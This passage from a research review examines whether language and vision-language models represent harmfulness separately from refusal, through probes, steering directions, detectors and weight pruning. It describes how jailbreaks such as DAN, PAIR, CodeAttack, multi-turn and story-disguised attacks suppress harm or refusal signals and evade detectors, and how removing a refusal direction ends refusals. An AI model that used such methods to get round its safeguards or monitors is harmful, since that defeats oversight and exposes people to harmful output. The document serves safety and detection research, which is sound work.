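The latents active for individual requests mostly represent content. Luo and colleagues labelled each latent with the nearest concept in their dictionary and listed the nine most active latents for three harmful requests. Some of these are shown below.

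| Request | Labels of some active latents |
| --- | --- |
| How to hack a computer system | "computer system", "violence", "aggressiveness", "copy" |
| How to set up a timeshare scam | "criminal record", "aggressiveness", "franchise", "trial" |
| An email demanding a ransom | "criminal record", "money laundering", "aggressiveness", "questionnaire" |

The "aggressiveness" latent appears in all three lists, which makes it the best candidate for a general harmfulness latent. But the images and captions that define this concept include stray dogs growling at each other, and a question about such a photo can be harmless. Three examples are also too few to show whether the latent stays inactive for harmless requests.

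The steering results are similarly ambiguous. The method also adds desirable latents to every activation, so some of the gain in safety may come from pushing the model towards a benign style rather than from removing harm. Luo and colleagues found that a larger $\gamma$ made answers safer but lowered MMMU scores, which fits this explanation. They also scored only the model's answers and did not test whether it still judged the requests to be harmful.

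There is some evidence that the images contribute. When Luo and colleagues built the concept directions from text alone, Qwen's JailBreakV-28K score from a second automatic judge was 0.85, compared with 0.90 for images and captions together and 0.56 without steering. Text alone provided more than four fifths of the improvement. This might mean that text directions work well on images, but in the examples they print, the text already contains the harmful request.

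Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control therefore seems useful for controlling many content concepts at once, rather than for isolating harm. For example, one MOSSBench test case pairs a picture containing cigarettes with a request for a brochure presenting a beach as a perfect family getaway. Both the original and steered models wrote the brochure, but the steered model began with a warning that smoking is harmful.

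## Probes that detect harmful inputs

A linear probe is trained directly on harmfulness labels, so it doesn't require a dictionary to contain a harm latent. But like a difference in means, it can pick up anything else that distinguishes the harmful inputs from the harmless ones. Most research on harm probes concerns text.

Researchers report either accuracy or AUROC (or AUC). Accuracy is the share of inputs a probe labels correctly at a fixed threshold. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The two measures can differ sharply. If every prompt in a new harmful dataset scores just below the threshold, accuracy on that dataset is zero, but AUROC is still 1 if those prompts all score above the harmless ones.

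### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Wang and colleagues, whose probe scored 0.0% on HarmBench, tested seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on the last token's final-layer activation, using harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful prompts from one of two other datasets. The ranges below cover all seven models and both sources of harmful prompts.

| Test prompts | Accuracy | Loss in percentage points |
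| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out prompts from the training sources | 98.8–100% | – |
| Dolly (harmless) | 79.2–95.2% | 4–21 |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 0.0–30.5% | 69–99 |
| AdvBench (harmful) | 0.4–43.4% | 56–99 |

The probes labelled most unfamiliar prompts harmless, whether they were or not. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from a badly placed threshold, but we can't tell from these accuracies.

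Several follow-up experiments suggest that the probes relied on wording and format. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored 84 to 100% on prompts from the training sources, usually above 95%. Probes on the first layer, where a model has done little more than look up the words, reached 94 to 98%.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. The probes still classified most of these cleaned prompts as harmful, with accuracy between 8 and 37%. When GPT-4o also paraphrased the cleaned prompts to change their structure, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100%.

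The recovery is weaker evidence than it looks because these probes tend to classify any unfamiliar prompt as harmless. The paraphrases might have been labeled correctly only because they no longer resembled the training data. Paraphrasing the harmful originals in the same way would test this. The errors on the cleaned prompts are harder to dismiss, although some of those prompts may have been strange, since GPT-4o's instructions suggested replacing "launder money" with "lauder clothes".

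The models may still represent harm. In the training data, harmful prompts came in one format and harmless prompts in another, so a probe could tell them apart by format alone. A small neural network trained on the same data failed on the cleaned prompts too. Yet when Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. That test used the original datasets, so trigger words could have helped the models as well. It also doesn't show whether a model judges a prompt's safety before being asked.

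### Training on many datasets

More varied training data helps, but only partly. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, then repeatedly trained probes on 17 of them and tested on the one left out. The malicious examples included jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and instructions hidden in documents that an AI agent reads, so "malicious" here covers more than harmful requests.

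| Model | AUROC, same datasets | AUROC, dataset left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

An AUROC of 0.91 on an unseen dataset is far above chance, so at least some of what the probe learned transfers to new data. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe caught 43% of HarmBench at the standard threshold, while Wang and colleagues' two probes caught 7.5% and 29% on the same model. But performance on any one dataset is hard to predict. Probes on Llama's activations caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the outputs of software tools, but probes on the smallest Qwen model's activations caught none of it.

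Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the source of a prompt was enough to label it. A classifier could identify the source from the activations 89% of the time.

Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the source. If these had been separate from the malicious signal, the probes should have generalised better, but performance fell by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Accuracy fell by 34 points on InjecAgent and rose by 21 on a dataset of malicious emails. Six other remedies, including reweighting the examples, improved performance by at most 0.7 points.

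We would expect this overlap if some kinds of attack appear in only one dataset, because no method can then separate the kind of attack from the dataset it came from.

### Early in training

Researchers can also apply the same probe to checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. High accuracy on very early checkpoints suggests that the probe relies on a simple feature.

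Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes on 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model. The probes had to distinguish morally loaded sentences from neutral ones, a task closely related to detecting harm. The two sentences in each pair differed in one word, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Average probe accuracy across layers rose from 59% before the model was trained to 94% after 4,000 training steps, then stayed near 95% up to step 36,000. By step 4,000, the model had been trained on about 8 billion tokens, less than half a percent of its eventual total.

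A classifier that only counted words scored 86% on the same sentences. This weakens a high AUROC as evidence that a model has learned a concept of harm, because a probe could score just as well on a model that had learned only which words tend to go together.

To test whether probes detect more than vocabulary, Reblitz-Richardson wrote 200 pairs in which the action stays the same and a milder word changes. For example, someone lies to their parents either to "protect" or to "humiliate" a younger brother. The pairs fall into four groups, depending on whether the motive, the target, the consequence or someone's role changes. A probe trained on three groups was tested on the fourth, which shares almost none of their contrasting words.

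| Training so far | Accuracy on the unseen group |
| --- | --- |
| None | 55% |
| 2,000 steps | 67% |
| 5,000 steps | 78% |
| 9,000 steps | about 82% |
| Finished model | 85% |

A word-counting classifier scored 60%. The probe's results here are much more convincing than the 95% on the easy pairs, because it can't succeed by memorizing particular words. It could still succeed by detecting whether the changed word is pleasant. "Humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are all negative, and a trained model would represent that similarity even if it ignored the rest of the sentence. Word vectors capture such similarities, so a baseline that uses them would be a fairer comparison than word counts.

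Models can also differ in ways that probe accuracy doesn't show. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned an early checkpoint separately on moral stories, repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and general prose. Probes reached 74 to 75% accuracy in all three cases, but they failed with less random noise after training on the repeated statements. Correcting for the size of the activations removed about two-thirds of this difference, and the rest was barely distinguishable from zero.

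### How many directions?

If probes for different kinds of harm all found nearly the same direction, that would support a single general factor. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B for each of 55 categories of harm, such as employment scams and weapons. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of the 55 probe vectors.

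However, each probe had only 10 harmful prompts, and the harmless prompts for every category came from Alpaca. Suppose that the direction for category $k$ is

$$v_k = L\,s + t_k,$$

where $s$ is the difference between the two sources, $L$ is its strength, and $t_k$ is specific to the category. If all these vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the largest component accounts for a share

$$\frac{55L^2 + 1}{55\,(L^2 + 1)}$$

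of the total. This passes 95% once $L$ is about 4.3. The probes would then look like a single harm factor even if $s$ were only a difference in writing style.

The words with the highest scores support this suspicion. On text from a separate dataset, the top ten for the weapons probe in layer 16 included "Talal", "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the". The top ten for the data theft probe in layer 19 included nine of the same words. The probes also transferred poorly. Their average accuracy on HarmBench and a set of school mathematics problems was 65%, or 60% when they read the main activations instead of the attention output.

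Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained new probes, which were again highly accurate. So even for one category, more than one direction carries information that separates the harmful prompts from the Alpaca prompts, whether that information is about harm or something else.

*Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026) reached a different result about single directions. The study used social media posts to compare trained probes with difference-in-means directions in four small models. It measured separation along the difference-in-means direction with Cohen's $d$, the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread within a group. If the scores are roughly normal, $d$ implies an AUROC of $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$, which the last column shows for one of the two datasets.

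| Model | Probe's AUROC | Cohen's $d$ | AUROC implied by $d$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.92 | 2.03 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.95 | 2.06 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.97 | 2.08 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.97 | 1.18 | 0.80 |

The probe works almost perfectly for Gemma, but the difference in means separates the posts much less well. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros take this to mean that Gemma's self-harm signal is spread across many dimensions rather than concentrated in one direction.

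But a linear probe also uses only one direction, $w$. Suppose an activation has two entries, $h = (H + n,\; n)$, where $H$ is 1 for self-harm and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is large random noise. The difference in means is $(1, 0)$, and scores along it are mostly noise. The probe $w = (1, -1)$ cancels the noise and recovers $H$ exactly. The result for Gemma therefore shows that the difference in means is a poor estimate of the best direction, not that no such direction exists. Some of Gemma's activations are also very large and were not rescaled, so a few noisy entries could have dominated the difference in means.

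The directions also change with depth, so even if self-harm has its own direction, it isn't the same one throughout the model. The average cosine similarity was 0.76 to 0.92 between neighbouring layers, but only 0.14 to 0.38 between the first and last thirds of a model.

On the other dataset, the probes' AUROC was 0.70 to 0.82, and their mistakes show that topic remained a problem. The probes missed posts that used metaphors and flagged posts by people campaigning for better mental health care.

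### Asking the model to classify the input

If a model judges harm only when asked, a probe should work better after a question. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message, read the activation at the end of the instruction, and then discarded the instruction so that it didn't affect the model's answer. As in Fomin's earlier work, they tested each probe on a dataset that was not used to train it. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in points out of 100, compared with adding no instruction.

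| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An irrelevant fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| "Read the message carefully" (in substance) | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify the input as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |
| Classify the input as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |

Asking for a classification improved detection in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. On Llama, AUROC for HarmBench rose from 81 to 91. Qwen had little room to improve.

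Surprisingly, asking the model to choose "A or B" worked about as well as "malicious or benign", although the instruction never said what A and B meant. If the benefit came from prompting the model to judge harm, naming harm should have mattered more. Naming harm did help catch more attacks when only 1% of harmless prompts could be flagged, but it made little difference to the overall ranking. A model asked to choose between undefined labels may sort inputs by the most obvious distinction, which in these benchmarks is probably between attacks and ordinary conversation. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself.

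One of their measurements does support a shared direction. In Gemma, the added instruction raised the AUROC for transfer between sources from 0.74 to 0.93. In Llama and Qwen, the AUROC was already 0.93 and 0.96 without it. These models evidently represent malicious prompts from different sources more similarly than Wang and colleagues' results suggest.

### Probes in a deployed system

Google has used probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models for cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how the probe designs performed on prompts unlike those in training, especially very long ones.

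The simplest design averages a linear score over all the tokens. Suppose that a 900,000-token prompt contains an attack of 20 tokens, each scoring 10, and that every other token scores −1. The average is about −0.9998, practically the same as with no attack. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected instead takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens:

$$\max_t\; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}.$$

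A small neural network computes each token's score $v_j$ and weight $\alpha_j$ from the token's activation. In the example, with equal weights, the result is 10 no matter how long the rest of the prompt is.

The table compares this design with simpler probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, given a written instruction to classify the prompts. The "Attention" probe uses the same kind of weights but averages over the whole prompt.

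| Error rate | Linear average | Attention | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
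| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

All the probes in this table were trained only on short prompts and conversations, so the selected probe's 3.0% on long attacks shows that it generalised well. The disguised attacks remain a serious weakness. Kramár and colleagues got the best overall results by sending Gemini 2.5 Flash only the roughly 8% of prompts about which the probe was uncertain, although the margins of error were wide.

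The harmless security questions, such as requests to explain how a past data breach happened, are the most informative for separability because they share a topic with the attacks. A probe that detected only cybersecurity would flag nearly all of them, but the selected probe flagged 6.7%. Activations therefore contain information about misuse beyond its topic, at least in this domain. However, the training data included similar questions. The selected probe also applies a neural network to each activation, so its success doesn't require a linear harm direction. The result doesn't show that the same quantity would detect fraud or a dangerous photograph.

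### HiddenDetect and image-text inputs

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, extended detection to VLMs without training a classifier. Their method starts from words that VLMs tend to produce when they refuse requests. At each layer, it converts the last token's activation into a score for every word in the vocabulary, using the matrix $W$ that normally does this only after the last layer. It then computes

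$$F_\ell = \cos(W h_\ell,\; r),$$

where $r$ is 1 for each word on the list and 0 for all the others.

The method uses a few safe and unsafe examples to choose a range of layers. It selects the range where $F_\ell$ is higher for unsafe inputs than for safe ones by a larger margin than in the last layer. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, this range is layers 16 to 29. The final score is the area under the curve of $F_\ell$ across the range.

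| AUROC | LLaVA-1.6-7B | CogVLM | Qwen-VL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XSTest (text) | 0.868 | 0.834 | 0.762 |
| FigTxt (text) | 0.976 | 0.962 | 0.866 |
| FigImg (requests written inside images) | 0.846 | 0.823 | 0.764 |
| MM-SafetyBench (mostly images) | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.910 |

The highest score, 0.997, is not the best evidence because a detector could separate the safe and unsafe examples partly by the kind of image and request. All the safe image-text examples came from MM-Vet, a test of general ability, while the unsafe ones were attacks, many with text drawn into the picture. The list $r$ was not fitted to these datasets, so it can't pick up arbitrary differences between them as a trained probe can. But the examples used to choose the layers included an image of an empty numbered list that the model had to complete, which is the format of the FigImg attacks. Harmless lists in the same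 format, such as steps for baking a cake, would be a much better comparison.

XSTest is a harder test because its safe prompts contain alarming words. LLaVA's score of 0.868 suggests that the method relies on more than vocabulary, though this result is for text alone.

The signal seems closer to expected refusal than to harmfulness. The 20 words on the list don't settle the question, because they include "harmful", "illegal" and "deadly" as well as "sorry" and "unfortunately". Jiang and colleagues provide stronger evidence by comparing direct requests with jailbreak versions of them. The jailbreaks had the same harmful aim, but their scores were lower and peaked in later layers, and the later the peak, the more often the attack succeeded. The lower scores fit a measure of how likely the model is to refuse, which should fall when a jailbreak works. A measure of harmfulness should have stayed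 high for both versions. Steering experiments can separate harmfulness from expected refusal more directly.

### Controls for a harm probe

Each of the following controls tests a different explanation for a probe's success.

| Control | Explanation it tests | Result that favours a harm factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched pairs | topic, wording or source | the harmful member of each pair scores higher |
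| Unseen categories of harm | a collection of narrower detectors | harmful inputs still outscore harmless ones on the same topic |
| Unseen modality | features of text or of images | the same $w$ and $b$ work without retraining |
| Shuffled labels | overfitting or leaks between training and test data | accuracy falls to chance |
| Untrained model | words or pixels that any network passes on | accuracy is much lower than in the trained model |

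Shuffling the labels matters because a linear classifier can almost always fit its training labels perfectly, even random ones, when activations have more entries than there are training examples. One of Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros's datasets had 400 posts, while a Gemma-3-4B activation has 2,560 entries. Only accuracy on held-out examples is therefore informative, and it should be 50% when the labels are shuffled.

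Shuffling the labels cannot reveal a topic shortcut, because it breaks the link between topic and label. A stricter control assigns each topic a random label and applies it to every prompt on that topic. If a probe learns these random labels as easily as the real ones, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about how the model represents harm.

A probe may be able to tell which words were present even in an untrained network, because the network still assigns each word its own vector and mixes the vectors. On Reblitz-Richardson's harder pairs, accuracy rose from 55% in the untrained model to 85% in the trained one, so training accounts for nearly all of the probe's accuracy above chance. If a probe scored 90% on both models, its accuracy would reflect patterns in the dataset rather than what the model learned in training.

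Testing a probe on an unseen category of harm requires both harmful and harmless inputs on the new topic. If a probe trained on fraud and violence gives high scores to every question about drugs, including those from pharmacists, it has not transferred a concept of harm. Studies should report both accuracy and AUROC, because the probe's direction may still separate harmful from harmless inputs in the new category when the threshold set on the training categories no longer works.

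The same applies to images, where a constant shift between text and image representations can push every image's score over the threshold. Testing on matched harmless images would reveal this. Jiang and colleagues tested images but did not include matched harmless ones, and the other probes described here take only text as input. None of these probes has passed all five controls.

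## Steering experiments that separate harmfulness from refusal

Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a probe that seems to detect harmfulness may only be predicting refusal. Steering experiments can distinguish the two. The main ones all used text-only language models, so they can't show whether the separation also holds for images.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction. Steering along it made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them stop refusing harmful ones. They found the direction by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones. Because models refuse most harmful requests and few harmless ones, this contrast mixes harmfulness with refusal. Researchers often assumed that the refusal direction also represented harm. Wollschläger et al. (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal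 in Large Language Models*, identified several refusal directions that work independently of one another, so the claim of a single direction was too strong.

### Two positions in the prompt

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks for harmfulness and refusal at different tokens. Chat templates add marker tokens after the user's instruction to show where it ends. Both the last token of the instruction and the last marker can draw on the whole instruction through attention. But the researchers had noticed that refusals depend on the markers, which suggested that something relevant to refusal happens between the two positions.

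They sorted plain instructions, without jailbreaks, into four kinds, according to whether the instruction was harmful and whether the model refused it. The two ordinary kinds, refused harmful and accepted harmless instructions, defined two clusters of activations. One way they scored any other activation was to compare its similarity to the centres of the two clusters:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}}).$$

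The two unusual kinds show what the clusters represent, because harmfulness and refusal disagree in them.

| Instruction | Closer cluster at the instruction's last token | Closer cluster at the last marker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful but accepted | refused harmful | accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | accepted harmless | refused harmful |

The activations therefore group by harmfulness at the first position and by the model's response at the second. The last token of the instruction was the only one of the neighbouring tokens tested where both kinds grouped by harmfulness in every model.

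The second row is better evidence than the first. Accepted and refused harmful instructions share topics and vocabulary, so they could cluster together for that reason alone. But models tend to refuse harmless instructions that look like harmful ones, and these should have landed in the harmful cluster if the first position encoded only alarming words.

Zhao and colleagues raise a second possible explanation for the clusters at the last marker. A model might accept a harmful instruction because it mistakes the instruction for a harmless one. The last marker could then represent the model's judgment of harm, including its mistakes, rather than refusal, and clustering can't show which of the two it represents.

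Other results fit the separation, though. Jailbreak prompts had low refusal scores overall, but some types still had high harmfulness scores. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. Zhao and colleagues used this signal to build a detector, Latent Guard. On jailbreaks that used persuasion against Qwen2, Latent Guard was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify unsafe text.

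### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues steered the models with a harmfulness direction computed at the last token of the instruction and a refusal direction computed at the last marker. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine of about 0.1. Yet steering along either one made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless instructions, so counting refusals could not show that the directions do different things.

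The reply inversion task separates them by changing which answer means "harmful". After the instruction, the researchers added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that judges a request harmful now has to use a word that normally begins a helpful answer. The results followed this pattern, illustrated by the researchers' own examples:

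| The user wants to make | Answer without steering | Steering | Answer with steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a cake | "No" | towards harmful | "Certainly" |
| a cake | "No" | towards refusal | "No" |
| a bomb | "Certainly" | away from harmful | "No" |
| a bomb | "Certainly" | towards refusal | "No" |

If the refusal direction made requests seem more harmful, it should have changed the answer about the cake to "Certainly", but it generally didn't. It changed the answer about the bomb to "No", the opposite of what a harmfulness direction should do.

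One objection is that the refusal rate in this task doesn't measure true refusal. It is the share of "No" answers, and a model that answers "No" has answered the question rather than declined to. Zhao and colleagues agree about the measure, but reply that they named the "refusal direction" for its effect, which is to make the model produce words of refusal, whatever form these take in context. They expect that without the instruction to choose between two words, the steered model would sometimes ignore the question and decline.

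The objection weakens the experiment's evidence about refusal more than its evidence about harmfulness. Steering along the refusal direction pushes the model towards "Sorry" in ordinary use and "No" in the task, so the direction could be little more than a preference for negative words. The unchanged "No" for the cake is therefore poor evidence that the model's judgement stayed the same, since steering pushed the model towards the answer it was already going to give. But no preference for particular words explains the effect of the harmfulness direction, which leads to a refusal in ordinary use and "Certainly" in the task, both of which are appropriate for a harmful request.

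The harmfulness direction could still work by changing how the model interprets the facts, for example by making the cake request look like a request for a weapon. A stricter version of the task would also ask the steered model what the user wants to make. The direction would control the judgement of harm and little else only if the model still answered "a cake".

### One harmfulness direction or several?

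Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varies more across risk categories than the refusal direction does. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, which analyzes the training of the language model Olmo 3 7B, likewise reports that the directions for subcategories of harm do not converge on one direction.

These findings don't rule out a general harm component. Suppose that each category's direction is $a + t_k$, where $a$ is shared and $t_k$ comes from the topic. If all of these vectors are perpendicular, $a$ has length 1 and every $t_k$ has length $L$, then the cosine between two categories is

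$$\frac{1}{1 + L^2}.$$

If their topic parts are orthogonal, the harmfulness directions for two categories have a cosine similarity of 0.5 when the topic part is as long as the shared part, and 0.2 when it is twice as long. Low similarity between categories can therefore result from imperfectly matched topics. Refusal directions are less affected, because models refuse fraud and violence in much the same words. Steering with one category's direction on requests from another would be a better test than comparing angles.

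### Separation depends on the layer

The harmfulness and refusal directions are more distinct at some layers of a model than at others. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computed both directions in Llama-3.1-8B from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The directions were most closely aligned around layer 12 and almost perpendicular at layer 27.

Both directions came from the same contrast between prompts, read at Zhao and colleagues' two positions. A low cosine between them might therefore mean only that the model stores the same information differently at each position. Chua and colleagues address this well with another pair of directions, computed from the first 32 tokens of the model's response. The new harmfulness direction contrasted harmful answers with benign ones, and the new refusal direction contrasted refusals with harmful answers. At layer 27, the two harmfulness directions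 were aligned, and so were the two refusal directions, but harmfulness remained nearly perpendicular to refusal. A change of position alone would not produce this pattern. At layer 12, however, all four directions lay along roughly the same axis.

Successful jailbreaks also affected the two directions differently at layer 27:

| Prompt | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
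| Ordinary harmful request | active | active |
| DAN, which gives the model a persona | active | suppressed |
| PAIR, which rewrites the request | suppressed | active |
| CodeAttack, which disguises the request as code | suppressed | suppressed |

All four combinations occur, so neither signal simply follows the other. The name "refusal direction" fits the third row poorly, because the model complied with these requests even though the direction was active. While the model was answering the DAN and PAIR prompts, its activations again resembled those for ordinary harmful answers. It apparently detected the harm once it was producing it, but too late to change its response.

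*HARC* is also the name of a training method that makes the two signals rise together. For a harmful prompt, training lowers

$$\max(0,\; m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\; m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where each $p$ is the cosine between an activation and the corresponding direction, and $m$ is a target value. For a harmless prompt, training pushes both cosines down to zero or below. The same rule applies to the response, and further terms reward explicit refusals of harmful requests and preserve the model's behaviour on harmless ones.

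After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were much better aligned in the trained layers and the layers after them. The average attack success rate fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen-2.5-7B, and the models refused fewer harmless requests. The explicit refusal training may account for some of this. The models kept their general abilities as the directions became more aligned, so a model can be useful without keeping harmfulness and refusal separate. In a model trained this way, a harm probe would be harder to distinguish from a refusal probe.

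### How harmfulness leads to refusal

Even if a model represents harmfulness and refusal along different directions, harmfulness should normally influence refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines this link in a multilingual model. The harm signal was strongest at layer 9, where harmful and harmless prompts differed by a Cohen's $d$ of 0.95, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.75. The change in activation that accompanied refusal was almost perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, and its size grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 affected refusal words, but the effect disappeared before the output. In the models that Zhao and colleagues steered, by contrast, the harmfulness direction did cause refusals.

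Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested the link between harmfulness and refusal by swapping parts of OLMo-3-7B's activations between matched requests, using 42 pairs. The swapped parts lay in a "moral subspace" spanned by three directions that contrast moral with neutral text. As the swap widened from one direction to the whole subspace, the model's moral judgements changed increasingly, but its refusals changed no more than they had with a single harm direction. Refusal in OLMo therefore depends on harmfulness, but about three quarters of what influenced it lay outside the moral subspace. This result may not generalize to other models, since refusal in Llama-3.1-8B responded to broader moral content.

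OLMo's moral subspace and refusal direction also appear at different stages of training. The moral subspace was nearly complete by the end of pretraining, when its cosine with the fully trained base model's moral subspace was 0.999, though later fine-tuning rotated it by about 40 degrees. The base model's best precursor of the refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with the final one, so most of the refusal direction seems to have formed in later training. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction, refusals fell from 25% to zero, while the moral judgement score changed by 0.02.

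Cosines are harder to interpret than these comparisons suggest. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. But in the four models that Reblitz-Richardson measured, activations at the last token before the answer vary mostly along 8 to 15 dimensions, so unrelated directions can easily have a much higher cosine. For OLMo, the cosine between the refusal and moral judgement directions was 0.10, and 95% of comparison values fell below 0.41. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine was 0.32 and the same 95% cutoff was 0.42, which is much weaker evidence of separation.

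### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Attackers can spread a harmful request over several messages that each look innocent. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) studied three automated attacks of this type on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Harmful and benign conversations became easier to separate as they progressed, and separation was best when the model could see the full history. Husieva and Alvarez point out that separation may improve simply because later messages are more explicit.

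One experiment compared the harmfulness directions with a direction from failed to successful attacks. The cosine similarities were low, and the harmfulness directions were more consistent across layers, which suggests that harmfulness and attack success are partly distinct. But attack success is an imperfect proxy for the absence of refusal, because an attack can also fail when the model misunderstands it or gives a useless answer. The experiment included no steering, so it can't show whether any of these directions affects the output.

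Harmfulness directions from different attacks also had only low to moderate cosine similarities, and those from one attack, X-Teaming, were almost perpendicular to the rest. Husieva and Alvarez suggest that the attacks follow different routes through a shared space. A simpler possibility is that each direction partly represents the attack's style, because the harmful examples were attacks and the benign ones were ordinary dialogues.

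### Producing harmful answers

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed a model's weights instead of its activations to study its ability to write harmful answers. They estimated how much each weight helps the model produce harmful answers, excluded weights that are important for ordinary tasks, and set the highest-ranked of the remaining weights to zero.

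Orgad and colleagues removed only 0.0005 to 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model. Answers to harmful requests then became much less useful, even when the researchers used jailbreaks or prevented the model from refusing. General abilities mostly survived, with the largest loss in following instructions. Removing random weights of similar size did not have this effect. When the researchers tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way, they could not separate it from other abilities, so the method doesn't make every ability look separable.

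The modified models could still detect harmful requests and explain why they were dangerous. Removing the weights for refusal did not remove the ability to generate harmful content. These results are good evidence that generating harmful content is distinct from both recognizing it and refusing to produce it.

Removing weights chosen using one type of harm also reduced other types. For example, removing the weights for malware reduced hate speech and instructions for physical violence. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Unified Mechanism*, called the mechanism "unified". The later version describes components "shared" across harm types, which fits the evidence better because the weights for different harms overlapped but were not identical. Orgad and colleagues stress that these weights are necessary but not sufficient for harmful answers.

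Two results suggest that the shared weights partly concern subjects the model has learned to refuse, and may not represent harm itself. The weights were much easier to separate in safety-trained models than in base models, and removing them made the models refuse harmless questions about personal finance more often. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the ability lost by removing the weights, so the underlying knowledge had remained.

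### What a steering effect can prove

Steering along a direction can change a model's judgement of harm even if the model itself uses a different direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that steering vectors are never unique. Their argument depends on vectors $v_0$ that leave the output scores unchanged, so that $J v_0 = 0$, where $J$ is the sensitivity matrix.

Such vectors need not exist. $J$ has one row for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary and one column for each entry in the activation. For Llama-3.1-8B, $J$ has 4,096 columns and many more rows, so all the columns can be independent. If they are, $J v_0 = 0$ only when $v_0$ is zero. $J$ also changes from prompt to prompt, and $v_0$ would have to satisfy the equation for every prompt.

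Venkatesh and Kurapath accept that $J$ can have full rank, but argue that in practice it is close to a matrix of much lower rank. Their evidence is that activations from 200 prompts varied substantially along only 57 to 63 dimensions in Llama. But this describes the activations rather than $J$, and a model may respond strongly to a change that ordinary prompts never cause. Also, 200 activations can't span more than 200 dimensions, so at least 3,896 of the 4,096 dimensions would have shown no variation in any model.

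A second argument comes from perturbing the steering vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, then used classifiers to score the generated text. With ten random vectors per trait, the average Cohen's $d$ between the original and altered steering was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen2.5-3B, below the 0.2 threshold under which they considered a difference negligible. The added vectors had length 1, so the change was small if the steering vectors were much longer.

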